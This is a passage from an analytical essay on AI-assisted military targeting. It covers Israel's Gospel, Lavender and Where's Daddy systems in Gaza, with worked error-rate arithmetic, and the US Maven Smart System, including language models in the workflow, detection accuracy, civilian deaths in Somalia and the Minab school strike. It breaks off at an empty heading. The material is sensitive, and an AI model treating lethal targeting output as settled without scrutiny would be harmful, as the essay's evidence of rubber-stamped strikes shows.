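The same memorandum told agencies to reduce unnecessary bureaucratic oversight, and the VA seems to have followed that part more closely. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes a separate investigation by the inspector general between October 2025 and February 2026. It found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without adequate safeguards or a way to detect patterns of error. The department's AI leaders told investigators that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards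 they considered impractical. The inspector general recommended that the VA evaluate the tools as high-impact, and the department agreed.

The memorandum does not cover AI used in national security systems, so it does not apply to the armed forces' targeting software. The Pentagon has its own rules on human judgment in the use of force.

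## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software to help choose what to bomb in Gaza. Journalists have described three systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a person on a target list comes home. Israeli intelligence officers said the army let them approve Lavender's suggestions after checking them for a few seconds. The military denies this and says an analyst independently examines every target.

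Most of the public information comes from two investigations by the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on anonymous testimony from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and its *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on anonymous testimony from six officers who had served in the war. The Guardian published the same testimony in April 2024, but +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024), so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

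### Buildings, people and homecomings

The Israeli military has spoken openly about Gospel. It called its May 2021 operation in Gaza "the first AI war", and in November 2023 its spokesperson said Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports the military's position that intelligence researchers, operational staff and legal advisers then examine each suggestion. Officers told +972 that Gospel's suggestions included the private homes of suspected militants.

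The dispute over Lavender is more basic, because the Israeli military denies using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a system that learned the features of known Hamas members and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender. +972 Magazine interprets his remarks as describing a system like it, while Nadibaidze and colleagues find other remarks of his closer to Where's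 Daddy. Either way, the military already had a system for identifying suspects before the war.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests how both accounts of Lavender could be partly right. Its designers may have meant it as a store of intelligence on people of interest, while officers under pressure used it to validate targets.

Where's Daddy appears to track mobile phones. Officers said that such programs tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family home, and that an officer then marked the house for bombing.

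| System | What it marks | What officers told +972 Magazine | What the military says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Buildings and other structures | Staff worked from a checklist and had little time for each target | It speeds up target production, and people review its suggestions |
| Lavender | People | It rated almost everyone in Gaza, and officers treated its output like an order | It is a database, not a list of people approved for attack |
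| Where's Daddy | The moment a listed person comes home | Its alerts led to strikes on whole families | The statement to the Guardian does not mention it |

### How a score becomes a list

According to +972's sources, Lavender gave nearly every resident a rating from 1 to 100. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched surveillance data for people with similar features. A person with several of these features got a high rating. The commander of Unit 8200 gave examples of such features in a 2021 book, published under a pen name, that does not mention Lavender. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

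War makes such clues less useful. By late November 2023, the bombing and Israel's evacuation orders had displaced 1.7 million people, according to the UN. Displaced people change address, lose their phones or lend them to relatives. If Lavender used features like those in the book, the war would have made many civilians look more like militants.

Lavender's errors could also come from its training data. A source who had worked with the system's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among their examples. As a result, the software would treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. Officers said it also flagged police, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

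Ratings become a target list only after someone chooses the score above which a person counts as a target. Suppose Gaza has 30,000 militants and the system gives most of them high scores. The figures in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Militants listed | Others listed | Share of the whole list that is wrong | Share of newly added names that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 600 | 5% | – |
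| 80 | 20,000 | 2,200 | 10% | 17% |
| 70 | 25,000 | 8,000 | 24% | 54% |
| 60 | 28,000 | 27,000 | 49% | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 10,800 names, and more than half of them are wrong, even though the error rate for the whole list is still only 24 per cent. Any useful score ranks people higher when the evidence against them is stronger, so each reduction in the threshold adds people on weaker evidence. Accuracy measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the names that a lower one will add.

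A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". His superiors kept demanding more targets, and his unit quickly got through those above the existing threshold. Lowering it was the easiest way to meet the demand. At times, he said, a broader definition of a Hamas operative also included police and civil defence staff.

Officers could also add people to the tracking lists. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he considered this a serious decision and said nobody at a high level had made it.

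### What the reported figures amount to

Four sources told +972 that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent of them correct. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, Lavender would have flagged 3,700 people wrongly. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, but because those residents far outnumber the people flagged correctly, even this low rate would make a tenth of the list wrong. Patriot crews faced the same base-rate problem.

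The two figures may describe different lists, though. B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 when the threshold was low, whereas the sample came from whatever list the army was using when it made the check. If 90 per cent of the longest list was correct, it contained 33,300 real militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find almost every militant there, including junior ones whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked before the war. More likely, the longest list had an error rate above 10 per cent, or the army defined militants broadly.

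The accuracy figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere says that the remaining 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians, so a check that accepted any affiliation would have counted some of those civilians as correctly identified.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person would need about 206 hours to check 37,000 people, or less than nine days of continuous work. This assumes that officers checked everyone on the list this way, which his testimony does not establish.

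B., who called himself "a stamp of approval", used the 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This could catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother or son, and B. thought most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. A separate check of the expected civilian deaths followed. The officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a rating, whereas participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiments could compare the machine's advice with a picture.

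The shortage of review time was partly the army's choice. A staff of 300 working eight-hour shifts could review all 37,000 people for an hour each in about 15 days, and the army's target production unit employed hundreds. Another officer defended the practice by saying that junior militants did not deserve the manpower. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026), an opinion article in the Israeli press, calls Lavender an inevitable part of the conflict. The army may well have needed software to sort so much surveillance data, but that does not explain why it did not require anyone to read the evidence before a strike.

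The military disputes most of this. It denies that there was a kill list, and says its directives require an analyst to verify that each target is lawful. The sources, however, describe what officers did rather than what the directives required. Ynet repeated the 90 per cent figure, but took it from the Guardian. Four sources support the number of people marked, but the claims about the 20 seconds and the lowered threshold come mainly from B.

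The sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said officers added tens of thousands of people to the tracking systems some weeks into the war. Without settled dates, it is impossible to say how many strikes followed from an unchecked rating.

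### From case files to volume production

In earlier wars the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Officers had to gather evidence of each commander's rank, find his address and learn when he was there, which they could do for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Officers could no longer keep up by hand, so the army used software to carry out the new policy.

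In 2019 the Israeli army set up a Targets Administrative Division to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, then the chief of staff, later said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new "machine" produced 100 a day, which would be more than 700 times the earlier rate. But Nadibaidze and colleagues report that in December 2022 he claimed only that the army identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, which is 12 times the earlier rate.

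The number of targets that Israel actually attacked is less dramatic. The totals come from +972 Magazine, and the daily rates are calculated from them.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

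Lavender cannot have caused the whole increase. Israel attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, before the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. Over the next 30 days the rate fell to about 410 a day. Half of the targets in those first five days were what the army calls power targets, such as residential towers and government offices. Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier operations said the purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The early pace owed more to looser rules and existing target files, some of which Gospel may have helped produce.

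Software removed an old limit on the bombing, the supply of targets. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets with military value after ten days to three weeks. The slowness of analysts forced commanders to stop or to argue for something new, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. In 2023 a senior officer told the Jerusalem Post that the army could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

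A member of the new division told +972 that it worked like a factory and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. American officers in Vietnam faced a similar incentive with the body count, but they were reporting on fighting that was already over. A targeting unit that inflated its output would have added buildings and people in Gaza to the list of bombing targets.

### Civilian deaths approved in advance

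Each target file for a private home gave the number of civilians the strike was likely to kill, and commanders set a general limit on that number. Under "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. An official who had worked on earlier operations said that homes with that marking were not always approved then, and that approval normally required a senior commander to be living there.

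One officer remembered a limit of 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and another remembered 15. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. For a single strike on some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. +972 Magazine contrasts this with the American campaign against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten said that the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

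Under a preset limit, an officer compares the expected number of civilian deaths with the number allowed, instead of weighing the target's military importance against the likely harm. The approval is formally rational in Weber's terms because the officer has applied the rule correctly, but the rule treats a cook and a rocket engineer alike. The limit also applies to each strike separately, so a thousand strikes, each within a limit of 15, could kill 15,000 civilians without any commander having approved that total.

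The number in the file was also uncertain. The magazine reports that software miscalculated how many people were in a house, and that some strikes hit homes after the target had left. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones. People living near a junior militant were therefore in more danger, because officers spent less time checking him and the bomb was unguided.

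The military says that it assesses the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each strike individually rather than by category. It also says that it chooses munitions with humanitarian considerations in mind, and that the clear majority were precision-guided. A record of who approved each strike and what estimate they relied on could show whether this is true.

### Killing without anger

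In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, point out that some of the worst killing in history was orderly and unemotional. They reject the argument, often made for military automation, that machines do not panic or take revenge. They argue that a system for killing encourages its operators to value the people they target less, and that it erodes the operators' own moral agency by leaving them little to decide. Both effects weaken restraints that depend on seeing a victim as human and feeling responsible for what happens. Their paper is about autonomous weapons, whereas in Gaza a person formally approved each strike.

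Some of the testimony fits their argument closely. One officer called low-ranking men "garbage targets". B. objected to bombing police officers partly because it wasted bombs. He also said he added nothing to the process as a human being.

But B. also gave the best-known defence of the system. He said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Clear rules can restrain a soldier who is angry or exhausted, and a log of decisions lets others check them later. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, accepts that faster analysis of more information may help commanders obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians.

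The account of the changing limits supports part of this reply. When the army reduced the limit to five, B. found it very difficult to attack, because a strike was forbidden if the whole family was at home. The rule restrained the officers until their superiors raised the limit. The same officers described the mood after 7 October as vindictive. Software may have kept that anger out of the ratings, but commanders could still act on it when they set the limits and demanded more targets, and the software then applied their choices to thousands of people.

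The older procedure also had rules and files, which is evidence against blaming systematic procedure in itself. It restrained the army because someone had to gather evidence about a particular man before the army could bomb his house. Renic and Schwarz's argument is strongest where a procedure removes that work and leaves only the approval of targets.

Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a summary of a +972 investigation, says the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the Lavender algorithm had flagged them. The broadcaster is openly hostile to Israel and its account is second-hand. If this account is right, the army's records can't protect people because they count mistakes as successes, and anyone who used them to measure Lavender's accuracy would overestimate it.

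### Research and investigations since 2025

Later research has mostly dealt with how to classify the systems and whether their use was lawful. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Lavender as an AI system that helps to identify combatants from patterns of behaviour, which the military has denied. The study is peer-reviewed, but its interviews were with Danish and American experts, so it adds no testimony from inside the Israeli military.

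Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that their use risked breaking the laws of war. In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Legal analysis can establish what follows if the officers' accounts are true, but not whether the 20-second check was a general practice or one man's habit.

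Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment appear to be thousands of legally defensible decisions. A strike file with a rating, an approval and a predicted death toll within the limit would look like careful work, even if nobody had examined the evidence.

The military told the Guardian in 2024 that it thoroughly investigates exceptional incidents. According to TRT Haber, it had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, and no senior officer had stood trial. Even if each case concerned a different target from the first 35 days, they would cover about 1 per cent of the 15,000 targets from that period.

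## The Maven Smart System in the US military

The Maven Smart System is software that US forces use to find targets, match them with weapons and pass them to an officer for approval. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video, and the data company Palantir later built a system that covers most of the targeting process. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In army exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled as many targets as about 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics ask whether the larger staff had also been catching mistakes.

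### From drone video to a program of record

A single drone mission could produce hundreds of hours of video, far more than analysts had time to watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, said that thousands of analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks and that hiring more people would not solve the problem. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, signed a memo that set up a team to apply AI to the problem. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, Work also wanted US forces to make decisions faster than China and Russia, which had acquired precision weapons of their own.

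Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project from day to day, wanted one screen that showed the whole battlefield. *The Bots of War* (Lewis-Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes how his unit in Afghanistan listed al-Qaeda targets in Excel, drew their networks in PowerPoint and wrote reports in Word, with no way to connect them. Cukor also wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to the operations staff who direct the fighting, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

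Google was an early contractor, but in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, while Microsoft, Amazon and others supplied AI models. From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans used Maven to look for Russian equipment. They passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", avoiding the word "target" because they did not want to become direct participants in the war. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the Americans once told Ukrainian forces about what they had identified as a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

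By the spring of 2026 the system had more than 25,000 accounts across the US military, and NATO had bought a version. The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in a March memo that Maven would become a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Projects with this status get regular funding from Congress and are much harder to cancel.

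### What the operator sees

Kevin Baker's essay on the kill chain in Artificial Bureaucracy describes Maven's screen based on Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material. The version US forces used in Iran may differ. Before Maven, operators worked in eight or nine separate systems and moved data between them by hand to build the case for a strike. Maven brings these systems together in a single map, where white dots mark objects. Each dot has coordinates, an elevation, a description and a friend-or-foe label.

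If a satellite photographs a truck that may be carrying missiles, an image-recognition program detects the truck and gives the identification a confidence score. With three clicks, an operator records the truck as a formal detection and nominates it as a possible target. It then appears on a board like those office teams use to track projects. The columns represent stages of the decision, including checks against the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire. The target moves from left to right as staff complete each stage.

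The software then compares the available aircraft, launchers and munitions, and presents a ranked list of pairings, each a course of action. An officer chooses one. Depending on who is using the system, it either sends the target package to another officer for approval or moves it to execution. One more click can transmit the coordinates to a weapon. Lewis-Kraus counts four clicks from identifying a target to destroying it.

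An officer can still refuse the strike, but by then the software has identified the target, located it and ranked the options. Staff officers have always narrowed a commander's choices too, but the commander could ask them why they had dropped an option. An Army artillery targeter told Manson that he was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" on possible targets. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he knew little about why the software had flagged them.

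### Whether language models rank targets

Maven combines several kinds of software that people often group together as "AI". Computer vision programs learn from labelled pictures to recognise objects such as vehicles. Data fusion combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other sources, so that staff can tell, for example, whether a radar contact and a shape in a photograph are the same truck. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds. Ordinary workflow software runs the board and its columns.

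Palantir added large language models to Maven in late 2024, years after the rest of the system was in use. The models summarise documents and let operators ask questions in plain English. Users could select Anthropic's model Claude from a drop-down menu until the Pentagon decided to phase it out in a dispute over limits on its use.

Baker argues that the public debate about Claude and the Iran war missed the point. He says that no language model in Maven detects targets, combines sensor data or matches weapons with targets. He points out that the Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, and that swapping one model for another is often a simple change of settings. This shows that the model is replaceable, but a replaceable part can still be important.

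Other reports describe a larger role for the language models. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance. GZERO Media, citing Manson, reports that the number of targets the system could process in a day rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 once it included language models.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Baker rules out some tasks, but not ranking targets by importance. An officer could give a language model reports on 50 sites that people or other software had found, and ask it to rank them. Baker relies mostly on public demonstrations, which might not show such a use. The instructions staff gave the models during the war would settle the question, but the Pentagon has not published them.

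Perhaps neither kind of AI found many of the fixed targets in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say that AI mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites, such as the naval compound next to the school in Minab that a US missile hit, usually come from lists that people have built over decades. When Maven supports a strike on such a site, it may only be moving an old list entry quickly through the stages.

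### A thousand decisions an hour

Scarlet Dragon began as a tabletop war game in a basement at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and grew into live-fire exercises across several states. Its organisers used the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their benchmark. About 2,000 people had worked on targeting for that whole campaign, and 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which is one every 3.6 seconds for the team, or one every 72 seconds for each soldier. If two people have to examine each target, each person has 36 seconds per target.

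Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gives a very different baseline. He said on Bloomberg television that planning for about 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, the work on each target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. He may have counted only the people who planned before the invasion, while the Army may have counted everyone who worked on targets during it. One person working 12 hours every day to prepare 2,000 targets in two weeks would have had about five minutes for each.

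The Army's goal of 1,000 an hour was for soldiers' decisions in an exercise, while GZERO Media's daily figures are estimates of how many targets the system could process. The two can't describe the same thing, because 1,000 an hour would be 24,000 a day. Neither account defines a processed target, and none of the figures was measured in the war. The table compares them with the number of targets US forces said they struck in Iran, and assumes that 20 people are on duty at all hours.

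| Rate | Targets per hour | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon goal, 1,000 an hour | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
| Capacity before language models, 1,000 a day | 42 | 29 minutes |
| Capacity with language models, 5,000 a day | 208 | 6 minutes |
| Struck in the first 24 hours of the war, 1,000 | 42 | 29 minutes |
| Struck in the first 32 days, 11,000 | 14 | 84 minutes |

The number of people who worked on targets for the Iran war is not public, and they must also have examined some targets they rejected. But even a team of 20 would have had far more than 72 seconds for each target struck, so the number of strikes did not require officers to approve targets after only a glance.

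An exercise is also a poor test of accuracy. A team can process as many targets as its predecessors and be wrong more often. Iraqi leaders hid in 2003, but nobody was hiding from the soldiers at Fort Bragg. The 20 soldiers also worked alongside Palantir's engineers and used intelligence that other people had collected.

### What the larger staff did in 2003

The Iraq campaign that served as the benchmark was very fast for its time. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were precise, but none of the strikes killed the leader it was aimed at. Garlasco left the Pentagon two weeks after the invasion to work for Human Rights Watch. On a visit to Iraq, he saw the crater that one of his recommended strikes had left.

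Baker blames speed, saying the strikes came too fast for the staff to discover that they were hitting the wrong buildings, but the record does not fully support that. A leader seen at a house may leave within the hour, so a staff that spends a day checking will probably bomb an empty building. The intelligence could also have been bad even if the staff had worked more slowly. But the failures show that a fast targeting process can keep producing strikes without anyone learning that the earlier ones missed.

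Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe made a more direct comparison in his study of how the coalition's air operations centre handled urgent targets in 2003. British and American officers took turns leading its shifts. The Americans pressed ahead, while the British stopped to reconsider the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe wrote that the British had "a very positive dampening effect" on the pace, and on several occasions a British officer kept the operation from moving too quickly. Shifts under British leadership had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage.

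Both groups worked in the same headquarters against the same enemy, which makes the comparison unusually useful. But the British also had stricter rules of engagement, so their shifts may have approved fewer strikes or turned down the riskiest ones. Friendly fire is rare enough that a few weeks without any could be luck. Baker does not give the number of strikes on each kind of shift, which would help show whether it was luck.

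Slow procedures involving many people can also fail. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA proposed an attack on a Yugoslav supply agency for which it had a street address but no coordinates. Analysts estimated the position from three outdated maps, and the bombs hit the Chinese embassy 440 metres away, killing three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not show it. Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studied the case, found that each review had relied on the one before, so each approval repeated the same error.

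On the night of the strike, an analyst called headquarters with doubts. Someone asked him whether he was worried about collateral damage, and he could not express his concern in those terms, so the strike went ahead. More staff or time would have helped only if someone had consulted a different source or known what to do with a vague doubt.

### Judgment that an organisation can't admit to

Baker's main argument is that any large organisation faces a "bureaucratic double bind". No set of rules covers every case, so someone has to interpret them and notice when a case doesn't fit. But the organisation gets its authority from appearing to follow rules. If it admitted that its results depended on particular people's judgment, outsiders could accuse it of being arbitrary or political. Its staff therefore exercise judgment while appearing only to follow procedure.

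Because nobody records this work, a reformer can easily mistake it for waste. An analyst may use a meeting to mention that a photograph seems old, but the meeting may look like a delay between two steps. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has written admiringly of bees, whose scouts pass on information without weekly reports or meetings. Baker replies that Karp has written bureaucracy into software rather than abolished it. The rules remain as columns on the board, but people have fewer occasions to question how the rules apply.

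The Air Force's 1998 targeting guide supports part of this. It described the stages of targeting as intertwined, with staff moving back to revise the objectives and forward to see what was feasible, and warned that good analysis was not a checklist. Maven's board moves targets in one direction. Baker describes nothing that would prevent an officer from sending a target back, but a team with a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour has a reason not to.

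The argument is hard to test because unrecorded work leaves little evidence. It could also be used to defend any old procedure, but some meetings waste time, and staff who copy coordinates by hand between eight systems will sometimes make mistakes. Over a decade, Cukor had watched soldiers and civilians die because nobody had put together information that the military already held. He defends Maven as a platform that helps people make wise and careful decisions.

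The military replies more broadly that speed gives people time to think. Shanahan wanted software to watch the video because watching it left analysts too little time to analyse it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, made a similar case in a statement broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*. He said that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions", and that humans always make the final decision to shoot.

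Whether he is right depends on how commanders use the time they save. If software cuts the search for a target from three hours to one minute, an analyst could spend the next hour looking for evidence that the target is a mistake, or nominating 60 more targets. Shanahan assumes the analyst will look for mistakes, but the Scarlet Dragon goal rewards nominating more targets. The Pentagon could answer Baker by publishing how long staff spent checking each target before and after Maven.

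*ABD, İran savaşında yapay zekayı nasıl kullanıyor, teknolojiyi sunan şirket ne diyor?* reports that the BBC asked Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, about the risk that commanders under time pressure would have their staff treat Maven's output as already approved. He said this was a question for the military, which decides who may approve what. The military does have that authority, but Palantir still designs the buttons and the order in which options appear.

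### How often the software is right

According to Manson, the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, a difference of perhaps three pixels, but the software could not. Microsoft at one point reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles", although one aim had been to distinguish men, women and children.

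The models improved, but their accuracy depends heavily on where the military uses them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on lungo.pages.dev, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly on snow and damaged tanks. Developers had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for use there.

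The most recent published figure, from Livingstone in March 2026, puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. The figure may come from older tests, and the military has not published results for Iran. It is also unclear what kind of errors make up the other 40 per cent. The software may miss four real launchers in ten, which would let some targets escape, or four in ten of the objects it calls launchers may be something else, which would require the people checking its output to catch every one of those errors.

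Even a correct detection does not establish that an attack is lawful. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

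### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A study by Namir Shabibi opens with the Barisha case. The Intercept published it in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and the monitoring group Airwars published it as *Maven's dawn*. US special forces introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is calculated from them.

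| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so some 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven could still have contributed to the deaths from extra strikes, since its purpose is to find more targets faster. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, is less certain, because a difference of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in four.

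The study does not claim that Maven caused the rise. President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities in March 2017. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that commanders needed near certainty that no civilians would be harmed before the declaration, and only reasonable certainty after it. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths.

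The looser rules were already in place for about nine months of the "before" period. Researchers could partly separate the effect of the rules from that of the software by comparing only those months with the period after December 2017, though they would have fewer strikes to study. They would still not know which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

Shabibi's more modest conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they do not rule out some benefit, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement from better detection. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

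The military has long disputed Airwars' counts. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reported that Airwars estimated US action had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two deaths. General Stephen Townsend, who led the command at the time, had written in 2017 about Iraq and Syria that Airwars' assertions were often "unsupported by fact". Africa Command accepts responsibility only if the evidence shows that a US strike more likely than not caused the harm. Airwars says its totals include only cases it could document, so they may be too low.

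A later strike in Iraq suggests that the military may not always know what part Maven played. On one night in February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria, and an official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped choose targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military acknowledged it had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. The military said it could not tell whether it had used Maven in that strike.

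## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and US targeting data still described the building as military. Staff entered it into the Maven Smart System, and nobody who reviewed it afterwards stopped the strike.

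The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies heavily on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. They thought the disaster resulted from many smaller decisions rather than a single one. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against it.

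### How many people died

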